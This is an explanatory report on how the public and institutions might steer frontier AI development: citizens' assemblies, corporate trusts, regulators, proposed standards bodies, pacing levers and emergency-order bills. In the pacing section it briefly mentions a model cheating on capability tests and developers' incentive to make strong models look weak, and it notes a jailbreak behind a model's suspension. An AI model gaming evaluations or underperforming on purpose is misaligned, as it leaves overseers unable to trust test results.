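AI companies have mostly asked the public how their models should behave. The simplest way is to invite comments, as Microsoft did for six weeks on its draft code. Anyone can respond, so companies mainly hear from people who already care about the subject and have time to write. Two research projects recruited participants instead.

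*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let the public write a model's constitution, the list of principles a developer uses in training. About 1,000 American adults used a website called Polis to propose over 1,100 rules and cast about 38,000 votes on each other's proposals. Software then grouped people who voted alike and looked for proposals with support in every group.

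The method scores each statement by roughly multiplying the shares of each group that agree with it, so the result can differ from a vote count. Suppose one group has 800 people and another has 200. A statement supported by 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A second statement, supported by 70% and 65%, scores about 0.46 and wins, although only 69% of all participants support it, compared with 76% for the first. This is a sensible rule for finding shared values rather than majority opinion, but it also gives a small group considerable power to block statements.

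About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. A model trained on it was as good at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and less biased in tests covering nine social categories. The effect on Anthropic's products was small. The company kept its own constitution for Claude but later added a principle on disability from the public one.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person saw between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. People agreed with the AI model about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs of answers, guessing would give 50%. Most of the disagreements were about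 political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. This gave participants more influence than most consultations do, but OpenAI chose the requests and made the final decisions. OpenAI admits that it didn't go back to participants to check that the changes reflected what they meant, and that people judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another.

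Neither project asked whether the company should build a more capable model, or how soon. Someone who thought OpenAI should stop training new models could only say which of four answers they liked best.

### Asking people where development should go

Exercises about the direction of development are much rarer. The usual tool for a question this big is a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lottery to mirror a population, which studies a subject, deliberates and makes recommendations. Most assemblies on AI have dealt with how public bodies should use it. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, 78 residents met on eight days between April and June 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*. In Snohomish County, near Seattle, 29 residents spent around 40 hours on rules for the county administration, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly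 develops AI guidelines for local government*. These questions are reasonable for a state or county, which can decide how its own offices use AI but has little influence over what OpenAI trains.

Taiwan probably has the best example of an assembly followed by a law. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers about online fraud, much of which used AI-generated images of famous people. About 450 people then discussed remedies in small online groups, and many wanted platforms to verify who was buying advertisements. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required this. Fraud was already a political priority, so the law might have passed without the assembly. The law also dealt with a harmful use of AI and did not address which abilities developers should build.

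A Swiss assembly came closer to addressing that question. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how a university research centre brought together 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland for four days in November 2025. They spent the first day and a half mainly learning about AI and questioning experts and politicians. They then identified eight clusters of issues, narrowed these to five, set objectives and wrote 20 proposals, settling some disagreements by vote.

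Some of the proposals would affect the direction of AI development. The assembly asked for a national AI strategy, a new federal office to carry it out, and long-term public funding for research, including Apertus, a Swiss language model whose weights anyone can download. It also wanted to tax providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, which would make some kinds of automation less profitable. Other proposals covered labels for human-made work, copyright, education and cybercrime.

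In their general message, the participants worried that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions by themselves. But none of their 20 proposals would slow development or restrict that ability. The participants may have kept their proposals closer to what Swiss authorities could do, since Switzerland has no frontier developer to regulate.

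The assembly had no formal power, and the organisers describe its results as a working basis for academic and political debate. It is too early to know whether the Swiss government will adopt any of them. An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended an assembly on AI policy and ethics, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent one in the United Kingdom. No frontier developer seems to have asked an assembly what the developer should train next or how fast.

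### Can 40 people speak for a country?

Critics of citizens' assemblies often object that the members aren't typical. The Swiss organisers published enough data to test this. They invited 7,000 people at random, and 734 answered a questionnaire. Only 177 of those, or 2.5% of the people invited, were willing and able to attend for four days.

| | Answered the questionnaire | Willing to attend | Took part |
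| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Right-leaning (8 to 10 on a scale of 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were better educated and less right-leaning than the people who answered, so the organisers adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to compensate. This worked fairly well. The 8.1% is three of the 37 people who gave their political position, and a fourth person would have almost closed the gap.

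But organisers can correct only for what they measure. Nine in ten people invited never replied, and the EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject put off some who didn't feel familiar with AI. People who avoid AI may have different values from people who give up two weekends to discuss it. Paying participants and visiting people who don't reply would help, but both cost money.

Forty people are also too few to measure public opinion. If an assembly votes 60% to 40%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points even with perfect random selection, so most of the public could disagree with the majority of the assembly. An assembly is more useful for producing proposals and reasons, which a pollster can then put to a few thousand people. A proposal supported by both the assembly and the poll has a much stronger claim to reflect shared values than one supported only by the assembly.

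The people who run an assembly can also influence it through the experts and questions they choose. In Switzerland, a professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the main introduction to AI, which covered Swiss initiatives, and the assembly later recommended funding for EPFL by name. The recommendation may reflect trust that participants already had in universities. In a questionnaire completed before the lectures, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Participants also rated the EPFL team's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. But they left with a more favourable view of AI, and the organisers can't tell whether that came from better information or from spending four days at an AI research centre. Organisers could let critics and supporters choose the speakers together, or run two assemblies with different speakers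 and compare the results.

People can have useful opinions about what AI development should aim for without knowing how to achieve it, though some people doubt that the public knows enough. With the proposed Swiss tax, participants mainly wanted companies to share the cost when they replace people. It would be hard to prove which job losses AI had caused and which would have happened anyway, but tax officials could look for a workable way to do it. Experts are better placed to say what a policy would do, but they have no special authority on whether a faster cure is worth a higher risk of accidents, and they disagree about that among themselves.

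### People outside the rich countries

Most of this evidence comes from rich countries, and all the polls above are American. Participants in OpenAI's project came from a wider range of places, including Kenya, India and Mexico, but they all had to read English and about a third lived in the United States. In a group of 1,000 people that mirrored the world's population, about 40 would be American and nearly 180 Indian.

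The imbalance matters because the harms and benefits of steering differ between countries. Slowing AI down may look prudent to someone with a good hospital nearby, but for someone several hours from the nearest doctor, waiting two more years for a reliable AI medical assistant could be a serious loss. That person may also have less protection if the system is faulty, and a poll of Americans can't show how they would weigh that risk against the delay.

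Bozeman's public values can't fill the gap either, since they belong to particular political communities and a list for the whole world would be much shorter. Stix and Maas note that other scholars have proposed overlapping consensus as a basis for cooperation on AI between cultures. Finding one would mean asking people in many more places. The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* lists several ways to do this, including linking local dialogues and adding AI to deliberations that are already planned. The second is probably the cheapest. The Collective Intelligence Project already runs regular surveys on AI, called Global Dialogues, with about 1,000 people across dozens of countries. These online surveys reach far more places than an assembly can, but they miss people without internet access.

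Leaving people out can also make agreement look stronger than it is. If the government in the voting example never asked group C, safety would beat speed and wide access by 34 to 33 each, and speed would beat wide access by 67 to 0. Majority votes would then give a clear order of priorities, with wide access last.

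## Who has authority over the direction

In September's Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Congress had not passed such a requirement by the end of November. Illinois comes closest with its audits, but each developer there writes its own safety framework.

A developer has to follow public opinion only when a body that can give it orders adopts that opinion. How likely a body is to do this, and how much its orders deserve respect, depend on whom it represents, what it can see, what it can compel, and whom it answers to.

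| Body | Represents | Can see | Can compel | Answers to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Humanity's long-term interests, according to Anthropic | What the company tells it | The election of most directors | Nobody directly; trustees choose their successors |
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | Humanity, under its charitable mission | Internal safety reviews | The replacement of directors; a halt to a release | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |
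| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | American consumers | Documents and testimony it demands | An end to unfair or deceptive practices | The president and the courts |
| CAISSI, the US testing centre | The US government | Models that companies choose to submit | Nothing | The Department of Commerce |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | The companies that join | Undecided | What its members agree to | Its members |
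| EU AI Office | EU citizens, through the European Commission | Documents, models and source code | Fixes, fines and withdrawal from the EU market | The Commission and the EU courts |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | The Chinese state | Services that companies register | Changes to public services, or their removal | The Communist Party leadership |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states | What participants bring | Nothing | The General Assembly |

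### Boards, trusts and foundations

Directors can change a company's direction faster than anyone outside it, because they can vote at their next meeting not to fund a training run. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects.

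Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance. They must own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's directors must consider the interests of a translator who has lost work to Claude, but the translator cannot force them to. The law also gives directors so much discretion that they could defend in court either a vote to delay a model for six months or a vote to release it at once.

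Anthropic's trust can elect most of the board, but it does not directly control what the company trains. If the trustees disliked a project, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. There seems to be no public case of the trustees using their votes to change the company's research.

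OpenAI's rules are more specific because the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on them. OpenAI began as a charity, and states supervise what happens to a charity's assets. The two attorneys general agreed not to object to the company's October 2025 restructuring, on certain conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the foundation can also halt a release even if it meets the company's own risk thresholds.

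In this rare case, public officials turned a judgment about values into a rule inside a frontier developer without a new law. They could not do the same at Google or Meta, which were never charities. The committee's halting power applies to releases, so it is unclear whether the committee could stop a risky internal project.

Formal authority can fail too. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Five days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but it could not run the company without its staff or Microsoft, its main supplier of computing.

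### Whom companies consult

Directors could partly make up for this by consulting the people their products affect. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared what official guidance recommends with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International. They then surveyed 130 people who work on commercial AI systems and interviewed ten of them.

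Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders as a way to share power over decisions. In the survey, only 11% of practitioners said they involved people to give them agency, while 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48% wanted a product that was easier to use. About 28% said their system affected the general public, but 4% involved the public in developing it. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who didn't use it, but 11% involved those people. Expecting a system to affect a group made no significant difference to whether the developers consulted that group.

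Consultation also came late. The most common methods were prototype and usability testing, and by then a company has usually decided what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objective with the people who would use it or be affected by it. One, who had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, said managers acted "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers".

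The sample has weaknesses. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and probably few of them worked at frontier developers. But Kallina and colleagues think their interviewees were unusually sympathetic to consultation, so ordinary practice may be worse. Someone who tests a chatbot the week before launch can complain about a confusing menu, but it is too late for them to suggest that the company build something else.

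### Washington in the autumn of 2026

In July 2026 the United States seemed close to creating a regulator for frontier AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test models for dangerous abilities for up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first, and later required for companies to deploy a model in the country. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator, with input from industry.

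Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

When company leaders called for a slower pace in September, the president threatened to use the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against companies that tried to slow down, as Austin recounts. But on September 29 he hosted the leaders at the White House, where they signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which the White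 House called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord also gave federal approval for the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards. They had wanted this approval because rivals that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. But the Accord doesn't change that law, so the companies depend on the administration's continued goodwill. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

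The next morning, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had attended the signing, revealed that the agency had been investigating several of the signatories for weeks. Days later, the president appointed him to a "Super Intelligence Force" that manages the government's relationship with the same companies. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted to know about possible violations of consumer protection law.

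The FTC can compel companies to act, and could use that power to make some voluntary promises binding. If a company falsely told customers that outsiders audit its models, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive and obtain an order against the company. Such orders usually last 20 years, with fines for breaking them. But this would give companies a reason to promise less. Relying on the FTC is also a poor way to carry out a public preference for caution when the agency's own officials want speed. One told reporters, "We need to win this SI race absolutely" ("SI" is the administration's new term for AI).

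Austin objects that none of this went through a legislature, an open process or a public vote. The companies got permission to cooperate on safety, but they also came under an investigation that the government could step up if it disliked how they cooperated. That gives the administration a lot of influence over the direction of AI development and makes it hard for voters to know what it has asked for.

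### A testing centre with no power to say no

The federal government has its own technical experts at the former US AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. News reports still used that name in late September 2026. After the Accord, the president issued an executive order to rebrand AI across federal agencies, according to *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026). By the end of November, Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) called the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

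The centre gained no new powers when it was renamed. Kornbluh describes its testing as voluntary and secret, and puts its budget at about $10 million a year. The Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. If CAISSI found a dangerous ability a week before a launch, it could warn the developer and other officials but couldn't delay the launch.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* criticizes the White House for refusing to disclose much about its voluntary process for testing models' hacking abilities. Congress therefore can't judge how rigorous the tests are. The government could say how many models it tested, how many needed changes and whether the developers made them, without publishing the details of an attack.

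Several bills would create more authority. One from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have the government choose testers to examine a model before its developer released it or used it widely inside the company. Of the proposals Kornbluh lists, this is probably closest to what the 86% said they wanted. It would also stop companies from choosing their own testers or avoiding a check by keeping a model to themselves, which are both weaknesses of current practice.

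### A FINRA without an SEC

On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

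SAFA would support outside testing before release, accredit auditors, write rules for reporting incidents, and spell out how companies should keep their earlier promises. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself, or how it would divide testing with the federal centre. 李 adds that they didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that American brokers fund and that can fine them or ban them from the industry. It has this power because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

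SAFA would have no such agency behind it. If it told a member to postpone a model, the member could leave and release the model anyway. Austin thinks Congress is unlikely to provide the missing oversight. A government could provide some of it without a new agency, for example by buying AI only from companies in good standing.

Even FINRA, the original, has failed at times. Its own 2009 review found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud, despite warnings from several sources. The SEC had also missed chances to uncover the fraud.

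Funding from industry is another weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares it to credit ratings before 2008, when banks paid the agencies that rated their products. FINRA addresses this by having more public governors than industry ones, though public governors can develop conflicts of interest over time. The article would go further by allowing only neutral, non-industry funds to pay for deciding what "safe" means, while companies could help pay for shared testing tools.

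It will also be hard to find experts who are independent. Candidates for SAFA's scientific posts reportedly include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the federal testing centre. The planners had not yet approached everyone on their list. Both are well qualified, but if Christiano took a post, he would have a role at a developer, at the government body that tests its models and at the industry body that sets its standards.

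Some people in the industry fear that SAFA would keep competitors out. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with Anthropic's mid-2026 revenue would spend about 0.04% of its revenue on it, while a new company with $40 million in revenue would spend half. SAFA could reduce this problem by basing its duties on what a model can do and by letting public funds pay for small developers' testing.

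### Brussels, Beijing and the United Nations

The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers of the democratic bodies. It can demand information, propose fines, require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, and as a last resort restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. This authority comes from a law that elected governments and the European Parliament both approved, but it mostly covers risk and market access. The office couldn't tell Anthropic to move compute from coding agents to medicine, and a company that accepted losing its European customers could keep training in California.

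China's government has more direct control. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. The government has shown in other fields that it can act fast. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin.

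The 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, which leaves much the same gap for internal use as the American laws. They also require content to reflect "core socialist values". China's government decides what these are, and citizens who disagree can't vote it out. It therefore has a good deal of the power needed to steer AI, but a much weaker way of finding out whether people share the values it steers by.

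The UN has the opposite strengths. In 2025, the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel whose reports the Dialogue receives. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* discusses how the UN should use it. At the Dialogue, a country with no AI industry can raise its concerns with governments that have one, but those governments don't have to respond.

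*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of the next Secretary-General critical, since António Guterres is stepping down after a decade in which he repeatedly called for guardrails. A Secretary-General can bring governments together and embarrass them, which is useful when rivals won't act first. But the United States and China can each veto a candidate, so an outspoken critic of either is unlikely to get the job.

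A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to build community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into the Dialogue. This would include people whose governments don't represent them, though it wouldn't give the Dialogue any power over developers.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly independent of governments and AI companies. They argue that companies and governments would accept a slower pace if they trusted their rivals to do the same, which requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Embedded evaluators could do some of the verifying, but Beijing has little reason to trust evaluators who were invited by American companies and judge them by the companies' own thresholds.

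The assembly's members would represent humanity's diversity. There is a precedent in the 2021 global assembly on climate change, whose organisers picked 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, then recruited people near each one through local organisations. A similar assembly on AI would have about 17 Chinese members and four Americans. That is fair by population, but it would give an American president an easy reason to dismiss the result. Giving extra seats to countries with frontier developers would reduce this problem but would treat people unequally.

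Independence would be hard to protect. Organisers couldn't recruit members across China without the authorities noticing, and some members would go home to governments that punish dissent. Secret votes would help a little. The money shouldn't come from AI companies or the governments leading AI development, which leaves foundations and smaller states.

Landemore and Tang don't think a slowdown needs a world authority with the power to enforce it. The assembly would instead have influence by reassuring each country that the other was complying. For example, it might recommend that no developer let agents choose research questions until outsiders had tested how well people could supervise those agents. Evaluators in the United States and China would report on the same test, and the assembly would announce whether each side was complying. An American senator who supported a limit could then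 answer the objection that China was ignoring it. This works only if both governments admit the evaluators, and a clear finding of non-compliance could just as easily speed up the race.

An earlier plan by Landemore alone, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, also relies on reputation. It would begin with a quick consultation through companies' own AI models, followed by online discussions between people, and then national assemblies that lead to a global one, with the UN as convener. The resulting principles would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court enforces that declaration, but governments that violate it suffer some damage to their reputation. Countries that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies. But the United States, one of the countries the principles most need to restrain, would have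 to help impose the chip penalty.

The quick stage could reach many people, since ChatGPT alone has over a billion monthly users. But the companies' own models would summarise what people said, including about the companies. Landemore cites an Economist investigation which found that many of 25 models showed more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries. Models from different developers could check one another's summaries, though they might share the same bias.

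Landemore has supported a global assembly since at least 2023, when *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed one alongside local assemblies. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should pay more attention to lasting democratic publics than to small groups chosen by lottery. Members of an assembly go home when it ends, while a trade union or political party can keep pressing a government for years and punish it at the next election. Ireland's assembly on abortion led to a change in the constitution because parliament put the issue to a referendum. A global assembly would have no parliament to take up its recommendations, so it would need organised supporters in Washington and Beijing.

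### Governments, agencies or companies?

All of these bodies are open to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that we should normally expect this. It can happen without bribery. A weak rule may cost each member of the public a few dollars and be worth millions to a company, so the company follows every hearing and the public doesn't.

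Elected governments have the best claim to decide what risks a society should take, because voters can remove them. But in 2026, the public opposition of two executives was apparently enough to stall an executive order, although large majorities of voters wanted binding rules. Legislatures are slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the AI Office began enforcing the Act's duties for general-purpose models more than five years later. A president can act within a day, but the events of September show how arbitrary such action can be. Most of the people affected by American decisions also can't vote in American elections.

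Expert agencies can follow technical evidence that a legislator can't, and they keep working between elections. Their dependence on industry is the main danger. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, partly because they had the expertise. Two crashes of the aircraft later killed 346 people. An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate, and it would have far less money to hire its own experts. Kornbluh points out that the US Supreme Court has also let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, which makes agencies more accountable to an elected official but less able to give that official unwelcome news.

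Self-regulation is the fastest option and draws on the best information. It has worked in nuclear power, another dangerous industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American companies set up an institute that inspects every plant and ranks it against the others. The companies took it seriously because another accident anywhere could have closed them all, and because the federal regulator could step in if the institute failed. AI companies share some of this fear, but the winner of an AI race might gain far more than the operator of the best-run power station could. They also have no comparable regulator behind them, and nobody chose them to decide how much risk the public should bear.

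The most promising arrangement would give each group the work it does best. A legislature would decide what level of risk is acceptable, an agency would assign the testers and enforce the result, and companies would build much of the testing equipment. The legislature could consult a citizens' assembly before deciding. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies set limits in advance, so that officials can respond quickly in an emergency without exceeding what the public would accept.

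Companies could still lobby the agency to delay its rules, but Kornbluh has a useful suggestion. In 1984, Congress set dates on which disposing of untreated hazardous waste on land would be banned unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards by then. A similar AI law could set a date after which large developers could not use a more capable model widely inside the company until assigned testers had checked it, unless the agency had written better rules by then. Companies would then have a reason to want the agency to finish on time.

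## Controlling the pace of development

Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every T months, and a decision about AI takes D months. Before the decision takes effect, the measure grows by:

growth during the delay = 2^(D ÷ T)

The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* reports Anthropic's view that the length of tasks AI agents can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. If that trend holds and Congress needs 24 months to pass a law and write the rules, agents that can do one-hour tasks when the hearings begin could do 64-hour tasks when inspections begin. If task length doubled every eight months instead, they could do eight-hour tasks by then.

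The figure is only illustrative. A system that can do tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as useful or as dangerous, AI systems do better on benchmarks than in real work, and nobody knows whether the trend will last two years. But in the formula, only the ratio of D to T matters. If Congress took 12 months instead of 24, it would face eightfold growth even at the faster rate, so deciding twice as fast helps as much as slowing development by half.

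Most of the recent debate is about the second option, slowing development without stopping it, which people in the industry call pacing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, reach a specified level of capability.

### What a government could limit

| Lever | What it holds back | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
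| Testing before release, with power to block | Sales to the public | The developer can keep using the model internally |
| Conditions on internal use | Research done by new models | Outsiders need access to check compliance |
| Limits on capability growth | The next jump in ability | Everyone has to accept the same measure |
| Thresholds on training compute | Very large training runs | Better methods achieve more with less compute |
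| Oversight of data centres | The supply of compute | It works slowly and affects every user of the chips |
| Emergency orders | One dangerous model | They come late and a government can abuse them |

Testing before release is the most familiar way to control the pace of development. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a programme in the Department of Energy that would test the most powerful models before developers could sell them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that participation would be mandatory above a compute threshold. The bill went to a Senate committee in September 2025, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) records no progress since. A rule like this mostly controls when customers get a model. If testing takes 30 days, the developer can use the model during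 that time to build the next one.

Conditions on internal use would deal with this directly. A regulator could require a developer to test its monitoring, or wait a fixed time, before a new model starts doing research.

A limit on capability growth might allow the length of tasks a developer's agents can complete to double at most once every eight months. Developers can't measure a model's abilities until they have trained it, so in practice the rule would restrict what they did with a finished model. They would also have a reason to make a strong model look weak. And cheating on the tests can make the result too uncertain to base enforcement on, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

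Compute is easier to regulate because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. Existing laws use thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations to decide who has to file reports. A government could turn such a threshold into a ceiling and raise it each year. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that these laws assume developers improve models mainly by making the initial training run bigger, when companies were already turning to methods such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A training threshold doesn't count the compute used for that reasoning.

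A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations in two years. A ceiling on single runs would also leave most research unrestricted, since final training runs use only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. Thresholds are still an easy way to decide which companies to examine more closely.

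Governments could also make the owners of large data centres register their chips, name their biggest customers or apply for permits. Refusing a permit would not affect the available compute for a few years, so these rules are a poor way to respond to a sudden danger. They are more useful for checking whether companies and countries keep their promises.

### Emergency orders

Two bills in the House of Representatives would let the US government stop a model quickly. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do.

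The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without warning the developer if there was no time. The order would take effect on delivery and last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it on a fresh finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office adds that the developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and that the developer could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover later models that the developer trained largely on the suspended model's output, so the developer couldn't avoid the order by renaming a copy.

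The bill is carefully designed as an emergency brake, but it would not control the pace of development in general. The Secretary could not issue an order just because a company was improving its models too fast for anyone to study them. Officials could raise the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so they couldn't respond if efficient methods made smaller models dangerous. The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports.

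The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is narrower. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a model, and the penalty for defying a shutdown order would be up to $20 million a day. That is about 16% of Anthropic's daily revenue in mid-2026, and far more than the $1 million fines in state law. Accounts of the trigger differ. Tom's Hardware describes an order after a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, while *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), published on the website of Rep. Lieu, one of the sponsors, refers to systems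 that "could cause" it. The difference matters because an order issued only after the harm occurs can limit the damage but not prevent it.

Both bills date from July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed that bill as in committee in September, and neither bill seems to have become law since. In August, Rep. Lieu called on Congress to act before the end of 2026 (Rep. Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

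### How Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

The US government has already had a frontier model withdrawn without either bill. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the government sent the company a directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for every customer that day.

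The government caused the withdrawal, but CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. It used export controls, which can treat showing a technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic evidently had no quick way to sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality.

The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it saw revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge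 whether the danger was real.

On June 26, the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

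In one respect, this is encouraging evidence of manageability, meaning that a legitimate decision can take effect in time and without excessive harm or expense. One letter took a leading model off the world market within hours, which was possible because Anthropic had not published the weights.

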